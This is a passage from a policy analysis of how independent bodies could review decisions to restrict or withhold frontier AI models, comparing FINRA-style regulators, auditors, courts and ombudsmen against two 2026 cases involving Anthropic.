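| Removal of members | Not specified | Not specified | Not reported | Only by the board |
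| Funding | Mostly from industry | From industry | Unclear | A charge on companies that supply computing power |
| Pay | Enough to attract world-class experts | Market rates | Not reported | About $1 million a year for top engineers |
| Appeals | Not specified | Companies can respond before an audit report is final, but no appeal is specified | Not reported | To the board, then the supervising agency, then a federal court |

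Only Thomas's version is detailed enough to judge. He wants board members to serve staggered terms of more than four years, which would make it hard for one president or one group of companies to replace them all at once. He argues that the president could not dismiss the members even after *Slaughter*, because the board would belong to a private organisation.

The method of choosing independent members is weaker. Each candidate would need the votes of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independent members. Thomas wants people whom both sides respect, but this rule would let developers block anyone they feared. A reviewer of access decisions could use the same board structure without giving the industry this veto.

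His funding plan has a similar problem. A charge on computing power would make the body less dependent on any one developer, and Thomas would have Congress set minimum and maximum rates so that nobody could deprive it of money. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell large amounts of computing power and also develop frontier models or invest in companies that do. The charge would have to be compulsory, and a dissatisfied company must not be able to delay payment.

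Google's plan would leave more control with the developers. In its early years, developers would hire auditors to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. They could also plan corrections before a report became final, and the report would go confidentially to the FARO. Each step has a sensible reason; for example, a public report might reveal a weakness that nobody had yet fixed. But together the steps look much like Gujarat's system before the experiment, and the plan doesn't include random checks.

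All of these proposals mainly concern setting standards and testing models, not reviewing access decisions made by others. Hassabis would start with voluntary tests up to 30 days before release, and later require a frontier model to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the testing body then refused to pass a model, that refusal would also be an access decision that needed a reviewer. Thomas gives developers a right to appeal, but gives none to a bank that a developer has refused access.

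### Whether the rules would favour the largest developers

Established developers could use such a body to put newcomers at a disadvantage, because they would help write the rules and can afford compliance costs that a small company can't. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* says that Google is also helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A reviewer of access decisions influenced in this way might study cyberattacks closely but never examine which hospitals went without a useful model.

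Hassabis replies in part by proposing to exempt models below the frontier and give open-source representatives a place on the board. Thomas would let developers elect the industry members instead of giving each company a seat, to make it harder for any single firm to push through rules that suit it. The government supervisor, not the members, would decide which companies must join.

But Thomas would exclude companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download, from running the organisation. Foreign developers would have to follow its rules without a vote. He has a reasonable security argument for keeping a Chinese company away from secret tests of American models. That argument doesn't justify excluding an American open-weight company from every decision, and Hassabis's board would be fairer on this point.

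Another reply is to restrict what AI companies' money pays for. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that none of it should pay for writing the standards. Companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Each company's funding would also be tied to model access for several years, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. This would be particularly useful to a reviewer, because UK AISI's experience with Mythos 5.1 showed how easily a developer can refuse access.

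### FINRA's own record

FINRA is not a very reassuring model. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules properly.

In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it applied the label to none, according to the consulting firm SLCG. SLCG's analysis found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it is not neutral, and FINRA may have had information that SLCG lacked. Still, a year without any use of this safeguard should have prompted questions.

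FINRA's defenders can point to its board, which FINRA says has 12 seats for public members, ten for industry members and one for its chief executive. Under a by-law quoted in FINRA's *Election Notice 20260406* (2026), a member's term ends at once if most of the other members find that the member no longer fits the category they were chosen for, such as a public member who takes an industry job. A reviewer could copy this rule, and should add one for members who take government jobs.

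On 2 November 2026, however, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public ones by one or two. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) explains that the public majority resulted from a 1996 enforcement case. The SEC had found that FINRA's predecessor failed to supervise the Nasdaq stock market properly and was too heavily influenced by traders there.

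FINRA argues that the main conflict ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff now control enforcement. It would keep a public majority on its audit committee. These are serious arguments, and the change might bring useful expertise. But Thomas cited the public majority on FINRA's board in July when he described the board he wanted for AI. If Congress creates an AI body on this model, it should require a public majority by statute so that the body can't later ask its supervisor to remove the requirement.

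### The constitutional limits on private regulators

Congress can let private organisations help regulate an industry, but it cannot give them the government's coercive powers without supervising them. The more a private body can force companies to do, the more control a public official must have over it. The Cato Institute cites *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which the D.C. Circuit found at an early stage that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

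This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants a private body for its independence from the president. In Thomas's plan, the supervising agency would approve the organisation's rules and budget, and could veto board candidates and punish the organisation. The president could not dismiss the board, but could dismiss the head of the agency. To limit this risk, Thomas would restrict the subjects on which the agency could rewrite rules and allow courts to review disputes. That would help, though the agency could still put pressure on the organisation by delaying its budget.

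In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Zac Morgan (2026) of the Washington Legal Foundation argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its staff enforce federal law without the kind of appointment the Constitution requires. The foundation has made the same argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If judges accepted it, the leaders of an AI body with similar powers might also have to be appointed by the government, and after *Slaughter* the president could then dismiss them.

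The Cato Institute proposes that several private bodies test models for different dangers, each under the agency that already handles the subject, while the government keeps the power to block a model. This fits the constitutional rules better. But the officials whose judgment is in question would still issue restriction orders, and a developer might look for the most lenient tester.

The constitutional objection is much weaker against a private reviewer that only publishes opinions, because such a reviewer cannot force anyone to do anything. The reviewer could not cancel a restriction order itself. But as with an ombudsman's advice, Congress could make the order lapse after an unfavourable opinion unless the secretary renewed it, so a government official would still make the legal decision.

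### Where the FINRA proposal stands

In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, according to Kahn. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was more critical, and wanted independent audits and a clear path from voluntary to compulsory tests.

A Bloomberg story in Claims Journal reported that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the Treasury plan but that Trump had not yet seen it. Under that version of the plan, the new regulator would report to the SEC. The SEC has long experience of supervising FINRA but little knowledge of cyberattacks or biological weapons. It has also become easier to control, because a new rule lets a single commissioner act for the whole SEC (McRitchie, 2026, *SEC Quorum Rule*).

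By September the plan had the regulator reporting to a Treasury official instead, according to Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. That month Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He could change his mind, but the post suggests he is unlikely to willingly give much power to a body he doesn't control. A compulsory scheme would also need an act of Congress.

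Thomas suggests starting with a voluntary arrangement in which the president would use the Defense Production Act to let developers cooperate, for example on drafting tests, without breaking competition law. This would do little to make a reviewer independent, because the president could end the arrangement.

Gadinis prefers to copy how international accounting rules are set. In 1973, the profession's own bodies formed a committee to write them. A new board replaced the committee in 2001. Its full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

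A reviewer of access decisions could use the same separation between the people who raise the money and the people who decide. But accounting standards apply to thousands of companies at once, and a president has little reason to care about most of them. A reviewer ruling on a president's order against a single company would face much more pressure.

### Paying and keeping experts

Governments struggle to hire good AI engineers because, by Thomas's figure, each one earns $1 million a year. CAISI's entire annual budget would pay for ten. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much, which is one of his main reasons for preferring a private body.

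An access reviewer would need a fairly small staff. If it employed 20 engineers at $1 million a year each and spent another $15 million on lawyers, security and computing, it would cost $35 million a year. These are assumed numbers, but the total is close to the minimum of $30 million a year that Meta had committed to its Oversight Board. Frontier developers could easily afford to share the cost.

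The reviewer may not have to match the developers' salaries, since some experts already accept less to work for METR or UK AISI. But people who take a large pay cut to study AI's dangers are likely to think alike about them. Higher pay would attract a wider range of people, including some who care more about what hospitals and small companies lose when a model is unavailable.

High pay also gives people more to lose. In Gujarat this may have encouraged honesty, because auditors who reported inaccurately had reason to fear losing the work. But high pay would discourage honesty if a reviewer's staff feared losing their jobs for offending a developer or a president, so good salaries need to come with secure contracts.

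Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a long-term career, with scholarships for people who agree to serve and rules on conflicts of interest. Without such measures, a few years at the reviewer could become the usual way to get hired by a developer. A one-year ban on joining any frontier developer or taking a political appointment after leaving would reduce the temptation, especially if the reviewer paid part of the person's salary during that year. A much longer ban would probably drive away the best candidates because their knowledge goes out of date quickly.

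Thomas would also borrow engineers from developers to help draft technical rules. Like other experts with a conflict of interest, they could give a reviewer evidence but should not judge cases.

### A checklist for the reviewer's independence

Some of the arrangements below would need legislation. In the United States, the protection against dismissal would work only for a body outside the executive branch or, perhaps, a purely advisory one.

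| Question | Safer arrangement | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | Several appointing bodies, so that neither the government nor the developers choose a majority | Independent seats stay empty, or go to people who recently worked for a developer or the administration |
| Who can dismiss them? | Only the other members, by vote and for published reasons | A member leaves soon after an unwelcome opinion, and nobody explains why |
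| Who pays? | A compulsory charge on the industry, fixed for several years and paid into a common fund | Money arrives late or shrinks after a critical opinion, or the reviewer asks one developer for extra help |
| Who assigns cases? | A clerk, by random draw among qualified people without a conflict | The same panel keeps getting one developer's cases, or a party learns who will judge before it files |
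| What may staff do next? | Nothing for a frontier developer or in a political post for a year, with part of their salary paid | The reviewer grants frequent exceptions, or several people leave for the same company or department |
| What does the reviewer publish? | Every opinion and dissent by a fixed deadline, along with its funding, conflicts of interest and any evidence it was refused | Critical opinions appear only after the restriction has ended, or dissents stop appearing |

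## Two 2026 cases put before each kind of reviewer

Secure funding and protected members are of little use if a reviewer rules after the restriction has ended. Lutnick's June order lasted only 18 days, so it is a hard test of how quickly a reviewer can rule. Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview left more time for review, but hardly anyone could have challenged it.

No outside reviewer ruled on either decision. The dates of events below are facts, but the verdicts and the dates on which reviewers would have finished are supposition, as is any account of the government's motive. Just Security pointed out in June that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could only guess why it had singled out Anthropic.

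### The June order, day by day

Counting Friday 12 June as day 0, Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued on day 11. Lutnick let chosen organisations use Mythos 5 again on day 14 and withdrew the order on day 18. Fable 5 returned on day 19.

The table assumes everyone filed as early as they reasonably could. For a lawsuit or an audit, that means Monday 15 June (day 3), because the letter arrived on a Friday evening.

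| Route | When it could have ruled | Basis for the estimate | Before the order ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence from BIS alone | By day 9 | Regulation | Yes |
| Licence after other departments reply | By day 39 | Regulation | Only if they replied early |
| Disputed licence | Day 53 to day 90 | Regulation | Very unlikely |
| Temporary restraining order | About day 5 to day 10 | Judges can act within days | Yes |
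| Preliminary injunction | Day 20, in force on day 27 | Anthropic's case in San Francisco | No |
| FRONTIER Act request for withdrawal | By day 14 | Bill | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act hearing | By day 30 to day 40 | Bill | Only if the secretary hurried |
| Audit by a team that knew the model | Day 10 to day 17 | UK AISI's usual testing times | Yes, barely |
| Audit by a new team | About day 28 | 20 business days of access | No |
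| Ombudsman's inquiry | Day 7, or after more than a year | An assumed one-week deadline, or the UN Ombudsperson's pace | Only with a strict deadline |

Two of the quickest routes lead back to the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have granted a licence by day 9 without consulting anyone. But the bureau's *Part 750* requires it to consider how reliable each party to a transaction is. BIS could have assessed a list of banks and power companies, but not Fable 5's hundreds of millions of users. At best, a licence would have restored Mythos 5 to named partners a few days before Lutnick did.

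An internal appeal was also available. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* lets anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action ask the undersecretary to reconsider it, so Anthropic or a customer might have qualified. The undersecretary must give written reasons and can suspend the action in the meantime, but has no fixed deadline. The undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, would have been judging a letter from his own boss, which S&P Global reports he later defended before Congress. An appeal might have produced the written reasons Anthropic lacked, but probably not a reversal.

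A court would have been more independent but slower. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, Judge Lin granted an injunction 17 days after the company sued but delayed its effect for seven days (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2026). At that pace, Legion would have won an injunction on day 28 and benefited from it on day 35.

A temporary restraining order is faster, and part of the case needed no technical testing. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies rely on when they treat remote use of software as exempt from export controls. A judge could have read those opinions in an afternoon. But the legal test for overturning an export control is very strict, and judges hesitate to interfere with national security measures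 at short notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" but still refused to pause the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label.

Sponsors introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on day 41, so it did not exist in June. Had it been in force on day 0, Anthropic could have asked Lutnick that day to withdraw the order, and he would have had to answer by day 14. If he had refused, he could then have summarily rejected a second request that offered no substantial new facts. Anthropic would therefore have had to choose between applying immediately and waiting until it had a better filter.

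The bill's rules on the content of an order might have helped more than its hearing. An order would have to describe any repair that could remove the danger, and it could apply only to a model that lacked a particular safeguard. If Lutnick had written the June order that way, Anthropic could have ended the restriction by installing the filter, though they might still have argued over whether the filter was good enough.

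### How quickly an auditor could have found the facts

Some outsiders already knew Fable 5 well. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test the safeguards before launch. One of the private teams might have been able to start work on day 3. UK AISI would have had more trouble, because the order barred foreigners from using the model.

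The central comparison was also quick to make. By day 0, Anthropic had reviewed what it believed to be the Amazon report and concluded that other public models had the same capability. By day 18, it had named eight models that could reproduce the report's one working exploit, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5. An auditor with the report could probably have repeated the comparison within a week.

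That would not have settled the whole dispute. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had led to the controls, a claim that no test of the model could confirm or refute. An auditor who saw only Amazon's report could also have assessed that bypass correctly but missed a worse one.

An auditor could also have searched Anthropic's records of the three days of public use before the shutdown for signs that anyone had exploited the bypass. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate ways around the safeguards. The earliest records would have been due for deletion around day 27, so the auditor would have needed to have them preserved.

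A verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act would have had seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The developer would then have had seven days to respond, and the verifier another seven to give its opinion. Even if the verifier had reached its conclusion on day 0, that opinion might not have come until day 21. The bill also lets the under secretary demand an extra assessment, but it doesn't let a developer require one that might clear its model.

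### What an interim ruling could have done

If a reviewer had given a preliminary ruling on day 7, the safest step would have been to make Commerce put its concern in writing, since Anthropic said on day 0 that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. The reviewer could also have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and let named organisations use Mythos 5, both of which Lutnick did a week later, on day 14.

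Fable 5 is the harder case. An exemption for Americans would not have brought it back, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. The reviewer might have let it return on condition that Anthropic sent every programming request to Opus 4.8, the older model that already answered requests Fable 5 blocked. That would have restored Fable 5 for lawyers and accountants but not for programmers. A technical team would first have had to check that users could not disguise programming requests.

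A judge's interim order might have led Anthropic to restore the model only for Legion, leaving other customers without access. Legion had asked the court to restore its own access while the case continued, according to Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026). In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not use an injunction to protect people beyond those who sued.

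An interim ruling that favours access is also risky, because shutting Fable 5 down again would not have undone an attack carried out in the meantime.

### Who could have challenged the April decision?

Speed mattered less in the April case. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview, and 63 days later it released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards. A month-long review would have finished in time to be useful.

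A European bank that Anthropic never invited to join Project Glasswing would have had trouble starting a case. Wingrove and Metz describe the project as invite-only, so the bank might not have had a refusal to complain about. Suppose it had asked for a review in mid-April anyway.

CAISI and UK AISI had no known procedure for hearing a customer's complaint. Either could have tested Mythos Preview against its best rivals if Anthropic had supplied a version without safeguards. The realistic remedy was a public statement on whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic said. By the end of April, CAISI would have been in an awkward position because the White House opposed wider access. The EU AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers.

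An external auditor would have needed an invitation from Anthropic. It would then have had to check a sample of the software flaws the model had found, along with the company's records of the decision. The bank could have hoped for a published report, and perhaps for Anthropic to be embarrassed if the report was critical.

The export licensing committees could not have acted, because nobody had applied to export anything. A board like the one academics proposed in 2022 would have been more useful, because it could have recommended access based on a short proposal from the bank. Anthropic would then have had to accept the recommendation or reject it openly.

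The bank could have sued in a US court, but a judge would probably have dismissed the case before Anthropic had to disclose any evidence, because companies have no general duty to sell.

An ombudsman with a right to see Anthropic's files would have suited the complaint best, if one had existed. If Anthropic had accepted JPMorganChase, a launch partner, because its software was critical and its security good, the ombudsman could have asked whether the European bank met the same tests. It could have recommended a new decision, or a compromise in which Anthropic's staff ran the model on the European bank's software.

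Most reviewers would probably have upheld the decision to keep the model from the general public. Anthropic said it lacked adequate safeguards, and a reviewer who doubted the danger would have risked a great deal by being wrong. The choice of partners was easier to challenge, because Anthropic published no clear criterion until June.

### How the reviewers compare

The ratings below are judgments based on the two cases. The mixed board and the ombudsman exist only as designs.

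| Reviewer | Independence from the developer | Independence from government | Expertise | Access to evidence | Speed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Fair: needs developers' models and computing power | Poor: answers to the commerce secretary | Good on danger, poor on lost benefits | Good: sees unreleased models and intelligence | Good: had tested the new safeguards by day 18 | Poor: advises, and officials can stop it publishing |
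| UK AISI | Fair: has criticised Anthropic but needs its consent | Good on US orders, weaker on British ones | Good on danger, poor on lost benefits | Poor: developers can refuse, as with Mythos 5.1 | Good if it already has the model | Poor: can only publish findings |
| External auditor | Fair: may lose access after a harsh report | Good unless the government licenses it | Good on tests, less tried on fairness | Good inside the company, poor on intelligence | Fair: about one to four weeks | Poor: can only report |
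| Export licensing committees | Good: developers do not appoint or pay them | Poor: the president has the last word | Fair: know foreign buyers better than models | Good: can see intelligence | Poor: 39 days or more once other departments are involved | Fair: can allow exports, but not order a sale |
| FRONTIER Act hearing | Good: the developer has no say in who decides | Poor: the secretary judges the secretary's own order | Fair: can draw on a technical assessment | Good: the secretary must disclose the basis for the order | Poor: up to 40 days | Fair: can end an order, but cannot touch withholding |
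| Mixed expert board | Good if developers cannot choose most members | Fair: depends on who appoints and dismisses them | Good: combines technical, security and customer knowledge | Fair: needs a legal right to documents | Good with a one-week deadline | Fair: advice, unless Congress makes an order lapse |
| US federal court | Good: judges need nothing from developers | Good: judges serve for life | Poor: few can assess a test | Fair: can compel evidence, but may hear secrets from one side only | Poor, except for a restraining order | Good against an order, almost none against withholding |
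| Ombudsman | Good if a statute guarantees the budget | Fair: depends on protection from dismissal | Fair: strong on procedure, must borrow engineers | Good with a right to the files | Fair: quick for a simple refusal, slow for secret evidence | Fair: can recommend that a developer reconsider |
| Company-funded appeal board | Fair: the company can cut its money or its cases | Good: officials do not appoint it | Fair: depends on recruiting engineers | Fair: sees what the company shows it | Fair: can hurry a few chosen cases | Fair: binds the company only where it has agreed |

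### Dividing the work

No reviewer in the table does well in every column, but a technical body, a mixed board and a court have different weaknesses. The technical body could establish the facts, the board could judge whether those facts justified the decision, and the court could hear appeals.

In June, on an assumed timetable, the order might have gone to the technical body automatically on day 0, and Commerce, Amazon and Anthropic would have had until day 2 to hand over their evidence. On day 5 the technical body would have reported whether the bypass worked and whether older models could do the same things. The board would have given a preliminary ruling on day 7. The full technical report would have followed on day 14 and the board's final opinion on day 16, two days before Lutnick actually withdrew the order.

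That schedule has almost no slack. If the technical body took two weeks over its first report, which UK AISI sometimes needs to produce a checked result, the report would arrive on day 16. If the board then took two days to consider it, it would rule on the day the order ended. The board therefore has to be willing to rule on incomplete facts and correct itself later.

Even if the board ruled on time, an appeal could make its ruling useless. If appealing automatically suspended the decision, Commerce could appeal on day 7 and keep the order in force until day 18 anyway. If the decision stayed in effect during the appeal, Anthropic could relaunch Fable 5 before a judge had seen the intelligence. A reasonable compromise would be an automatic 72-hour suspension that only the judge could extend.

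The bodies may also disagree, or appear to. For example, the technical body might find the bypass trivial while the board upholds the order because of secret intelligence about a foreign army's plans. Those conclusions are compatible, but the public would suspect that the board had ignored the engineers. The board should have to state that it accepts the technical finding and is upholding the order for a different reason. If it thinks the finding is wrong, it should ask a second team to repeat the test, even though that takes more time.

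Appeals should all go to one court. In the spring, Anthropic had to fight the Pentagon's label in two courts because officials had used two statutes. Lin granted an injunction on 26 March, and it took effect on 2 April, according to Jones Walker. On 8 April the court in Washington refused to pause the measure it was reviewing, so Anthropic had won and lost much the same argument within two weeks. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this for emergency orders by sending every challenge to the federal district court in Washington.

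The hardest problem is a company that refuses to cooperate. In June, Anthropic had a strong reason to cooperate because its models would otherwise have stayed switched off. In April, it could have refused to show the technical body anything. The board could then have said that Anthropic's safety reason was unsupported, but this would not have brought the bank any closer to getting access.

Fines would have to be large. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for obstructing a verifier is up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a month's refusal might cost $30 million, while Wingrove and Metz put Anthropic's valuation at more than $900 billion. The bill's penalty for violating an emergency order, $10 million a day, would be a better starting point.

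Officials can refuse as well, and fining them achieves little. A nonprofit watchdog has already had to sue the administration for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If an order lapsed whenever the government withheld its evidence, the board would not have to wait for a lawsuit like that. But Congress would have to pass that rule, and the president would have to sign it unless Congress overrode his veto.
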